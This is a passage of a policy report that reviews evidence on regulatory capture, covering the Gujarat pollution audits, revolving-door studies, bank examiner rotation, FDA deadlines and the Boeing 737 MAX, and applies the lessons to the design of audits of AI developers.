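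About six months after the last audits, an independent survey measured the plants' pollution directly. Plants under the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution (0.30), while the fall in air pollution (0.05) was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although the researchers think the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had long records of breaches.

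The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Pollution fell mainly at the dirtiest plants, probably because they risked closure if an auditor reported truthfully, while most other offenders could expect only a letter. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, fewer than 10% of the board's responses were closure notices or orders to cut off its electricity. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% were.

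The researchers changed how plants were checked, then measured detection and correction, while the same board went on deciding whom to punish. Better detection led to correction only where plants expected a serious penalty. About 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit in the first year, so honest auditors could not help with them, and the researchers suspect that they included the dirtiest plants under the old system.

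### Why no single element gets the credit

In the Gujarat trial, every plant under the new system got all the elements, so comparing the groups gives only the effect of the whole package. The trial does not show on its own that auditors should not be paid by the companies they audit, or that backchecks work.

Statistical analysis cannot divide the 23-point gain among the elements, because their effects may depend on one another. Suppose that auditors tell the truth only if the plant cannot choose them and they also fear a backcheck. Removing either element would then eliminate the entire gain, so crediting each with the loss caused by its removal would give a total of 46 points. If either element were enough by itself, removing one would change nothing, and this method would credit neither with any effect. The trial data fit both possibilities equally well.

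Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the elements depend on one another. Higher fees without backchecks would let auditors pocket the difference or hand it back to the plant. With backchecks but no random assignment, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency because it brings in clients. Random assignment without a regulated price might leave auditors too little money to do the work. They also cite Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, who found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

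Testing the four elements separately would have required many more plants. Each element could be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations, and about 30 plants per combination would have been too few for a reliable answer.

The researchers have some weaker evidence about individual elements. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, which suggests that the pay made auditors more honest. But the researchers did not randomise when accuracy pay began, so anything else that changed for those auditors at the turn of the year could have contributed, including which firms took part. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately after a recent backcheck at one of their plants, apparently because they realised it could happen again. The researchers call this finding tentative.

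### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Even without separate estimates, the trial is strong evidence that professional standards and limits on auditors' other business are not enough to keep a company-paid auditor honest. Gujarat had certification, rotation, a cap on workload and the threat of disqualification, yet 29% of readings were still false passes. The same audit firms reported differently under different rules, so a regulator that only looks for trustworthy firms may be neglecting the rules that affect how honestly they report.

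Duflo and colleagues cite related evidence from finance. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared the ratings that two credit-rating agencies gave to the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. This comparison is consistent with the experimental evidence, though it is not itself an experiment.

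A market can sometimes reward honest auditors without such a reform. Duflo and colleagues found some signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices even in Gujarat, and they accept that this effect may be stronger where a few large firms dominate. They doubt that it is enough, given the record of concentrated markets in the United States. When Congress reformed company audits after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, it considered requiring companies to change auditors regularly. Three former heads of the securities regulator supported the idea, but Congress did not adopt it. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

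The researchers roughly estimate that the Gujarat reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the backcheckers might begin to collude with the auditors. When auditors are paid from a common pool, the body that assigns them and sets their fees could be tempted to favor industry, so it needs to be independent of industry too.

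For AI, the trial is most useful for judging schemes in which developers choose and pay a licensed auditor or private regulator, as several of the private oversight proposals described earlier would allow. Anyone who expects such an auditor to report unwelcome facts, including under the audit provisions in new American AI laws, should bear the burden of proof. But the Gujarat arrangement would be hard to copy. There are hundreds of polluting plants, and a competent auditor can learn the layout of one in a day. Only a few developers build the most capable models, and an auditor may need months to understand one developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors must learn a client's business first, it may be better to assign them for longer than a year. A longer assignment would also give the auditor more time to become friendly with the developer.

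### More inspections in Gujarat

The same researchers ran a second experiment at the same time, on the board's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) covers 960 plants, including those in the auditor trial. The researchers roughly doubled the inspection rate at half of the plants and assigned the extra visits at random, so that inspectors could not choose which plants to visit more often. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trials, recently retired board staff made the extra visits, and the average rose from two to four a year per plant.

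Extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. Among plants that had not also received a letter reminding them of the limits, the share of readings within the limits rose by about 2.5 percentage points from a base of 60%, which could be chance (*Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, 2018). The letter made no significant difference either. Plants that would have been just over a limit moved to just under it, but pollution did not fall overall.

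This seems odd because the board could be harsh. In one case in the board's files, it inspected a plant in September 2008, ordered it to close the following January, found its new equipment inadequate, ordered it to close again in May, and let it reopen in June after the plant had changed its production process. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' summary for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, also explains that most plants already had the required pollution-control equipment, which worked well when they used it, but lacked a reason to run it.

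The explanation again lies in how the board decided when to act. It punished only the worst polluters, so an average plant could have been inspected every day without facing a penalty. Extra random visits uncovered many more moderate breaches but no more extreme ones, because inspectors were already visiting the plants responsible for those. In the board's files on plants that got no extra visits, about 83% of the rounds of dealings between board and plant ended with no further action by the board. That outcome was only 12 to 18 percentage points less likely when the last reading was more than five times the limit, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. The 83% includes plants that had already fixed the problem, so it is not the share of breaches that went unpunished.

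Becker's condition for deterrence depends on p, the chance that a company is penalized for a breach. p equals the chance of an inspection, multiplied by the chance that the inspector finds the breach and the chance that the board then acts on it. For an average plant, the chance of a penalty after an inspection was close to zero, so doubling the number of inspections doubled p but still left it tiny.

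Inspectors' freedom to choose their targets was valuable. Left to itself, the board visited half of the plants less than once a year, but it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the board assigned itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of randomly assigned inspections would have. This figure comes from simulations with a model they fitted to the experiment's data, so it depends on the model's assumptions, unlike the small effect of the extra visits.

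The result complicates Laffont and Tirole's remedy of reducing an agency's discretion, because removing discretion over visits in Gujarat would have lost two-thirds of the benefit of each inspection. It is also some evidence that industry had not captured the board's choice of which plants to inspect, since a captured board would have steered its inspectors away from the dirtiest ones. It does not rule out capture of the board's penalty policy, which was lenient toward moderate polluters.

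The board still had poor information, because a couple of visits a year, each about half an hour long, cannot show what a plant emits on other days. The researchers therefore recommend better monitoring, with milder but more certain penalties. A new AI authority would start with even less information, because it would have no inspection records of its own, while the board had years of them. If it must rely on developers to say which models are risky, its targeting will depend on their honesty. Some random checks would then be worthwhile, since they would also show what the targeted checks miss.

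### Workplace inspections in California

Random workplace safety inspections reduced injuries in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen.

In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, the insurance payments for injured employees. The average cost of an injury was therefore about a fifth lower too, although a few expensive claims can shift such an average substantially. The researchers found no detectable effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings, which matters because companies often oppose inspections by arguing that they destroy jobs.

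The California study measures the combined effect of the enforcement process, from inspection to correction. An inspection can lead to a warning, a fine or simply a manager's decision to fix a machine, and the comparison does not separate these. It therefore shows that enforcement by ordinary inspectors can work, but not which part made the difference.

The contrast with Gujarat has several possible explanations. In Gujarat the extra visits came on top of inspections that plants already received, and each additional visit may matter less than the one before. Gujarat's board also rarely punished moderate breaches. Many workplace hazards are cheap to correct once someone points them out, while running pollution equipment costs money every day. We can't tell from the two studies which explanations are right, because the places, industries and laws all differ.

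### Measuring the adequacy of an AI safety test

All three experiments relied on outcomes with established measurement methods. Two engineers using the same instrument at the same chimney should get roughly the same reading, and injuries and their costs can be counted. Pollution and injuries are also common enough that researchers can detect a change across a few hundred sites in about two years.

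Many AI safety standards have neither advantage. Suppose a developer must test adequately whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Two competent teams may reach different answers because one tries more prompts, gives the model better tools or has more expert staff. If one team misses a danger that the other finds, it may have been careless, or it may have followed a reasonable method that happened to fail. The Gujarat accuracy score subtracts a true value from the auditor's figure, and here there is no accepted true value. Linking pay to that score could penalize honest disagreement or lead auditors to guess what the backcheckers will say. Researchers also cannot count the disasters that a better test prevented, because the harms that these standards are meant to prevent are rare.

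Some requirements in an AI standard avoid this difficulty. A checker can establish whether a developer ran the tests it claims to have run, whether it ran them on the version of the model it released, and whether its report matches the raw results. A second team can rerun a fixed set of questions under the same settings and compare scores. Backchecks of these requirements could work much as they did in Gujarat, if the checkers get access to the model and the records. To use backchecks for vaguer requirements, an authority would first have to define an adequate test, and developers would want a say in that definition too.

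## Statistical studies of hiring, fees, donations and court deference

Few regulators let researchers assign inspectors at random, so most evidence on industry influence comes from records that agencies and courts already keep, such as patent decisions, bank ratings, lawsuits and judges' opinions. Researchers search these records for comparisons that come close to an experiment, such as similar cases involving two companies, decided by one official who later took a job at one of them.

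### Two predictions about the revolving door

Officials who hope to work in industry may go easy on the companies that could hire them. Economists call this the rent-seeking or quid pro quo hypothesis, and De Chiara and Schwarz's model of promised jobs is a version of it.

The human capital hypothesis predicts the opposite. If companies hire former officials for their knowledge of the rules, ambitious officials have a reason to master the rules and enforce them aggressively, because hard-fought cases let them show their skill to future employers. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) explain in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* that officials who expect firms to want their expertise will work hard at enforcement, while those who expect firms to want their access to former colleagues will avoid making enemies.

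They tested the two hypotheses on trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the period, 58% of the lawyers were still at the SEC and 31% had left for private law firms, which may represent clients before the SEC. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally. They ignored whether the SEC won or settled, because 93% of cases settled and the SEC can settle from a strong position or a weak one.

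SEC lawyers who later joined law firms had collected larger damages in cases that involved damages, but otherwise differed little from their colleagues. The differences were larger for those who joined firms specialising in defence against the SEC. Moving from the middle of the specialisation scale to its 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood that the SEC charged the chief executive. This supports the human capital hypothesis.

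deHaan and colleagues argue that talent, which might help lawyers both win more and attract better offers, does not explain the pattern by itself. They found the pattern only among lawyers bound for specialist firms, whereas talent alone should produce it among all good lawyers who leave. Their results also held when they allowed for law school, experience and the likelihood of leaving. They did find some signs of rent seeking. Future specialists were more lenient on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if they later joined firms with many former SEC staff. In a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, people who had come to the SEC from private law firms were no softer or tougher than others.

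The study's main weakness is that it only covers cases after the SEC files charges. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could let an investigation lapse before then, and the SEC does not publish the names of those it investigated but never charged. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before any litigation. To address the problem, deHaan and colleagues looked at cases with heavy press coverage, which lawyers would find hard to drop, and saw no difference in outcomes. This evidence is indirect and does not cover cases that got little press.

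### Patent examiners and their future employers

Researchers can study individual decisions more closely at the US Patent and Trademark Office, because one examiner decides each application and the correspondence names the law firm that filed it. Many examiners later join such firms for much higher pay. The office sorts applications by technology and then assigns them roughly at random within a small specialist unit, so an examiner cannot pick a favoured firm's easiest cases. Supervisors must approve the decisions but have little time to check them.

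In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018, revised 2024), Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the examiners' later employers. Examiners granted 63% of the applications. They granted applications from firms that later hired them 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than applications from other firms, a relative increase of 12.6% to 17.6%. The lower estimate accounts for differences in how lenient examiners are and in the quality of firms' applications.

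A remaining possibility is that an examiner admires a particular firm's work, grants its applications because they are good, and later applies there for the same reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several further tests to rule this out:

- Examiners do not know which firm will have a vacancy, so those seeking a job should favour likely employers in general. Examiners were about 5 percentage points more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, even though those firms never hired them.
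- The favour to future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth, when firms were hiring.
- People tend to take jobs near where they studied. Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old universities, and examiners who stayed in government did not. They had chosen their universities before they saw any firm's applications.

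The patents that examiners granted to their future employers were also of lower quality, judging by citations in later patents, a rough measure that economists use. They received 21% to 27% fewer. Examiners narrowed these patents less, too. They typically make an applicant add about 65 words of qualification to the broadest claim, but required 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words from a future employer, although errors in the claims data make this result less reliable.

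Tabakovic and Wollmann conclude that their analysis indicates regulatory capture. Under Carpenter's test, it shows a shift towards the industry but not that the firms intended it or did anything to cause it. The researchers stress that no explicit deal is necessary, since examiners may just avoid annoying people they are about to ask for a job. Such behaviour falls somewhere between a bargain and cultural capture, and a rule against bribery would not cover it.

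They do not recommend banning such moves. Patents from examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations overall than their colleagues' patents, so these examiners may have done better work on all applications except those from their future employers. A ban might also discourage capable people from joining the office.

### Careers across the bank regulators

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied the movement of staff rather than their decisions, using 34,064 career histories of current and former American bank regulators from a professional networking website. They reasoned that if officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer would move to the private sector when and where enforcement was strict. Instead, more left when their agency was issuing many severe orders against banks in their state. More people also joined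 the regulators at such times, and that effect was much larger.

Lucca and colleagues prefer an explanation they call regulatory schooling, in which people join a regulator to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to banks. If they are right, officials may favour needlessly complex rules, which can raise the cost of compliance without closing any enforcement gap.

The researchers call their own evidence "admittedly naïve", and it is the weakest of the three tests of the revolving door. Years with many orders are often years when many banks are in trouble, and those banks want staff who understand regulators, regardless of how those people behaved in office. Individual favours could also be common without changing the totals.

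Their data are better evidence of an agency's ability to keep staff. About 88% of those who entered bank regulation in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who entered two decades later. The median stay was six years, and people with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others. An AI authority competing with developers for engineers should expect at least as much difficulty keeping staff, and the resulting shortage of expertise would weaken its checks even if every official were strict.

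### Why the results disagree

Tabakovic and Wollmann attribute the disagreement mainly to the level of detail. They compare how the same examiner treats different firms, while the banking study compares states and years. deHaan and colleagues know each lawyer's future employer, but their result is about the lawyer's general toughness, not toughness towards the defendants that employer represented.

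The future employer's interests probably matter as well. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC gets more work when the SEC is aggressive, whereas a patent law firm earns its fees by obtaining patents and so loses money when examiners are tough. A developer that hires from an AI authority resembles the patent firm, since it gains directly from a lenient reading of a safety rule. A consultancy that sells compliance advice is closer to the defence firm, because strict enforcement brings it clients. Officials who hope to work for a developer are therefore the greater worry, although nobody has tested this for AI.

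Other reviews also find that the results vary by agency. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that whether the revolving door is desirable can depend on the department. This evidence does not support a general claim that the revolving door causes capture, or that it does not.

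### Bank examiners who take turns

American banks can choose between a national charter and a state one, and the choice determines who supervises them. This makes leniency hard to measure. If state examiners give better ratings on average than federal examiners, they may be more lenient, or sound banks may prefer state charters.

A 1994 law let state and federal examiners take turns examining state-chartered banks, to spare the banks two examinations a year. The examiners usually alternated every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 months for smaller ones. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), called CAMELS after the initials of its parts, which include capital, asset quality and management. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used the rotation to compare the ratings that the two kinds of examiner gave the same banks between 1996 and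 2010.

Researchers can separate an examiner's leniency from a bank's soundness by comparing state and federal ratings of the same bank. State and federal examiners take turns on a set schedule, so trouble is as likely to arise before a state visit as before a federal one. If federal examiners came only when a bank was in trouble, they would give worse ratings without being any stricter.

Federal examiners issued 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the level at which supervisors become seriously concerned. State examiners issued 55% of the upgrades. A typical bank's rating therefore worsened in federal years and partly recovered in state years. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for the management score, where examiners have the most room for judgment. Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans under federal supervision. Some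 began adjusting their books before a federal visit, which would make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

CSBS (2012), the professional association of state bank supervisors, objected to the study's first draft. It said that researchers cannot treat state and federal ratings as independent, because the examiners share findings and often work together, particularly when they expect a downgrade. That is true, but cooperation should narrow the gap between their ratings, and a large gap remained. CSBS also argued that a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate. This is a better objection, because the rotation shows that the ratings were inconsistent but not which were right.

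Agarwal and colleagues answer it with evidence on later outcomes. States whose examiners were more lenient than federal ones had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay government aid after the 2008 crisis. Those comparisons are between states, however, so the rotation of examiners does not rule out other explanations. State examiners were most lenient where the local economy was weak, and a weak economy also causes banks to fail. Stronger evidence is that a wide gap between the two examiners' ratings of a bank predicted that it would later get into severe trouble.

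In their 2012 first draft, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues wrote that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. The published *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) reports no support for explanations based on officials' self-interest, including the revolving door. Local unemployment explained the most, and shortages of money and skilled staff also contributed. State officials seem to have gone easy on banks to protect local jobs, while part of the cost of failures fell on a national insurance fund. Local voters might approve of this leniency even if voters nationally did not, so a finding of capture depends heavily on whose interest counts as the public's.

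The study raises a concern about any AI standard that several authorities enforce, since identical rules can produce different results even without corruption. It also suggests a test in which two authorities examine the same developer in turn, on dates they set in advance. Their disagreements would show how much the outcome depends on which authority does the examination.

### Political spending and nuclear inspections

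Companies can also influence enforcement by showing that they are ready for a political fight. *Flexing Muscle*, a 2005 article by the political scientists Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, models political spending as a signal to the regulator. A company that spends heavily shows that it could respond to an unfavourable ruling by appealing to legislators who control the agency's budget or powers, which gives the agency a reason to leave it alone. The model predicts that big spenders will comply less with the rules yet face less monitoring, and that companies with publicly visible problems will cut their spending.

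Researchers compared the political spending of the parent companies of 63 privately operated American nuclear plants with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record of inspecting those plants. They found strong support for the prediction about spending and monitoring, and weaker support for the one about visible problems. In this account, the company need not ask the agency for anything, because the agency can see what it spends.

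The evidence is a correlation, and companies that spend more on politics may differ in other ways. Large operators may spend more on politics and also run better plants, in which case inspecting them less would be a sensible use of staff. Statistical controls can reduce this problem only for qualities that researchers can measure. Nuclear plants did not switch between politically active and inactive owners on a fixed schedule, so this evidence has no equivalent of the bank rotation.

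### Drug approvals before a deadline

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies for reviewing their drugs. The fees paid for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that approvals had since bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. Drugs that the agency approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimates had wide margins of error, and FDA staff disputed the underlying data in a letter to the journal.

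Deadlines produce bunching wherever people have more work than time, whoever pays them, so approvals can cluster before a deadline without industry influence. Critics of the fees can still read the pattern as influence, since companies pay the agency and want quick answers. Reviewers may settle easy applications early and leave difficult ones to the end. The drugs they approve late would then be riskier from the start, and haste would explain only part or none of the later safety problems. Patients who needed new treatments also wanted faster decisions, so the deadlines themselves do not show a shift away from the public interest.

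The fees and deadlines both began in 1992, so comparing approvals before and after that year cannot separate their effects. A better test would examine agencies that have only one of the two. The deadline also requires only a decision, so a reviewer in doubt can refuse the drug or ask for more evidence. If reviewers approve doubtful drugs under time pressure, refusing must be harder, perhaps because it takes more work to justify or brings complaints from the company. Industry influence could enter at this point, but approval dates alone do not reveal it.

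A deadline can weaken a standard without changing its text. If an AI statute gives an authority 30 days to object to a safety report, the easiest response is to do nothing. If the authority is short of staff, many reports will pass because time ran out, and the record will look the same as if officials had read and accepted them.

### Courts and companies' own compliance programmes

Courts can weaken a standard after an agency or an injured person has brought a case. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how this happened in US employment discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination without specifying in detail what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with written policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these from company to company until most people saw them as the normal way to comply.

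Edelman called the result legal endogeneity, meaning that organisations help to produce the content of the law that regulates them. She described three stages in which judges first mention an employer's policies and procedures, then treat them as relevant to whether the employer discriminated, and finally defer to them, inferring fair treatment from their existence without asking whether they work. *When Organizations Rule*, a 2011 paper by Edelman and co-authors, examined about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that deference became more common over time and was more likely when the person suing had little power.

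In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence based on their internal procedures when a supervisor's harassment had not led to dismissal or a similar penalty. The employer had to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the remedies it offered. This required more than a written policy, but a court that asks only whether a policy existed and whether the employee used it rewards employers for having one, whether or not it works.

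Part of the rise in deference may have been justified, since employers' procedures may have improved between the 1960s and the 1990s, and judges can properly give weight to good procedures. The opinions are also an incomplete sample, because most disputes end before a judge writes one. The findings do not show capture in Carpenter's sense. Many employers adopted these procedures in good faith, and judges came to share a common view of good management without anyone lobbying them. The pattern is closest to cultural capture, with professional habits influencing judges as regular contact with industry influences agency staff.

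Management-based regulation makes this kind of deference more likely because it requires companies to write the documents that judges may later accept as proof. If a rule requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, a judge must decide whether the developer managed its risks, often with no outside measure of adequate management. The framework will look professional, and expert witnesses from the industry may testify that it matches common practice. That testimony could be accurate even if every developer's framework omits the same test.

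Deference in court would also weaken enforcement before trial, because an authority that expects judges to accept a developer's framework will settle for less or bring no case. Legislators can limit this by stating what a framework must achieve and what evidence counts. A judge can then ask, for example, whether a bad test result ever delayed a release.

### Breaches that nobody records

Each of these designs measures a difference between groups of decisions. The patent study shows favour towards some firms over others, and the bank rotation shows the gap between state and federal examiners. These designs cannot detect leniency that every official shares. For example, if state and federal examiners had both overlooked the same risk, their ratings would have agreed.

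Tabakovic and Wollmann's method has a serious limit for AI. They could detect favouritism because examiners dealt with many firms and later joined only one of them. An authority that supervises four or five large developers, any of which might hire its staff, has no comparable group of firms that are not potential employers. If its officials were equally lenient towards all the developers, the method would not detect any favouritism.

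Records of breaches cause a different error, because they include only the breaches inspectors find. Suppose two companies each commit 20 breaches, but inspectors visit the politically active one half as often and find 5 breaches there and 10 at the other. The active company then appears to commit half as many breaches. A researcher who adjusts for the companies' compliance records will conclude that the lighter inspection was justified. Studies that begin with court cases have the same problem, because they omit investigations that officials dropped.

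To solve this, someone independent has to examine a sample of the cases that officials passed or never opened, as the backcheckers did with the Gujarat auditors' readings. More records of the same kind would not be enough.

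## Investigations after disasters in aviation, oil, construction and nuclear power

After a major disaster, governments often appoint investigators with powers that researchers lack. The investigators can demand emails, test records and testimony from both the company and its regulator, and reopen approvals granted years earlier. They may learn what the company wanted, whom it asked and what the regulator knew at the time, which is the evidence of intent and action that Carpenter's test requires. Four investigations since 2010 give detailed accounts of how a safety standard was weakened.

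### Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019. On both flights, a faulty sensor misreported the angle at which the wings met the air and set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. A single false reading could activate the software because it relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

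Before a manufacturer can sell a new aircraft design, it must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets federal safety rules, which require that any failure that would prevent a safe landing be extremely improbable. How closely a system is examined depends on how dangerous its failure would be, and the manufacturer makes the first assessment of that danger.

The FAA delegates much of this work. Its Organization Designation Authorization programme lets a unit inside the manufacturer test equipment and approve designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing employs the members of its unit, known as authorized representatives, though they represent the FAA. Supporters of this arrangement argue that manufacturers have more expertise. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a travel blog's defence of delegation, puts the FAA's certification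 engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more.

Democratic staff wrote the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation in which they received about 600,000 pages of records. They reconstructed how MCAS passed certification:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
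- In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Their minutes warned that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative concurred.
- In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS wrongly. Boeing kept the design that relied on one sensor.
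- In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail surface at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

The safety rule was first weakened at the interpretation step, because neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny. It was weakened further at the checking step. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm has to pay the agency to conceal what the agency knows, but at Boeing the people with that knowledge were already company employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who replied had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

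Much of this conduct was legal. The committee's staff acknowledged that no rule required Boeing to disclose the simulator result, and that authorized representatives did not always break FAA regulations or guidance by staying silent. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The staff took this as proof that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed, since two planes of a model certified as compliant had crashed within five months.

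The staff also attributed the FAA's poor oversight to "regulatory capture". Their best evidence is that FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. In a draft internal survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents believed that nobody would address safety concerns, and 43% thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

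The MCAS evidence supports a charge of capture less strongly, because much of it shows concealment. An official who had never heard of the redesign was not favouring Boeing by failing to question it. Influence more plausibly explains why the FAA depended so heavily on Boeing's staff, but Congress had also encouraged delegation, most recently in a law it passed in October 2018, the month of the first crash. Industry had lobbied for more delegation, but legislators could also have honestly believed that the FAA lacked the engineers to do the work itself.

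Democratic staff wrote the House report, so its conclusions could be partisan, but staff working for Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, also criticised the FAA. They reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, and that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

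The Department of Transportation's inspector general gave a less dramatic account in February 2021, reporting in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA had followed its established process and still significantly misunderstood MCAS. The auditors also concluded that Boeing's arrangements under the delegation programme (ODA) "do not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent", as quoted in Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. If officials can follow every step and still miss the danger, a regulator's record of completed procedures is weak evidence that a standard is working.

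### What changed at Boeing after the crashes

Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA a say over who may represent it inside a company. Punishment was slower, and in February 2022 the House committee's leaders, DeFazio and Larsen (2022), wrote to the inspector general about the FAA's reluctance to consider civil enforcement over the MAX. One unresolved issue was a cockpit alert that warns when the two sensors disagree. The alert was part of the approved design, but Boeing had delivered aircraft knowing that it did not work on most of them.

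In November 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. But the MAX crashes came from the design itself, and the FAA did not withdraw Boeing's authority to help certify designs.

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Boeing's factory had left off the bolts that should have held it, KGW reported, citing the accident investigators' preliminary findings. FAA inspectors had by then taken over from Boeing the job of signing the final certificate for every new MAX, but that was not enough to catch the fault. An inspector at the end of the production line can easily overlook missing bolts behind a wall panel.

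The agency's checks during production were also poor. In October 2024, the inspector general concluded that they were not effective (DOT OIG, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, 2024). The FAA had carried out more audits than its own rules required, but it did not use data to decide what to audit or design its audits to assess production as a whole, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024). When the FAA audited Boeing more deeply after the door-panel accident, it found that the company had broken production rules, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. The number of audits would therefore have been a misleading measure of enforcement.

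Fortune (2025) reported that the FAA was seeking $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including the door-panel accident. Boeing's 2024 revenue was more than $66 billion, or about $3.1 million every 25 minutes. By Becker's condition, a fine of this size could deter almost nothing by itself. The FAA's limit on monthly MAX production, imposed after the accident, probably cost Boeing far more.

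The FAA has since returned delegated authority to Boeing in stages. It renewed the company's general authority for three years in May 2025. From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft again, with the company and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) then returned the task to Boeing for all of these aircraft from 20 July 2026, because eight months of alternating had produced "comparable production quality findings".

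Alternating weeks between FAA and Boeing inspectors resembles the rotation of state and federal bank examiners, and it gives the FAA much better evidence than it had earlier. In August 2023, officials tried to restore Boeing's authority without objective criteria, according to View from the Wing, which attributes the finding to the inspector general. For the 787, they relied on only three inspections. Under the alternating schedule, however, Boeing knew when the FAA was comparing its work, so its staff had a reason to be unusually careful. As with the bank examiners, both sets of inspectors could also have missed the same defects. Random backchecks by a third group might reveal these.

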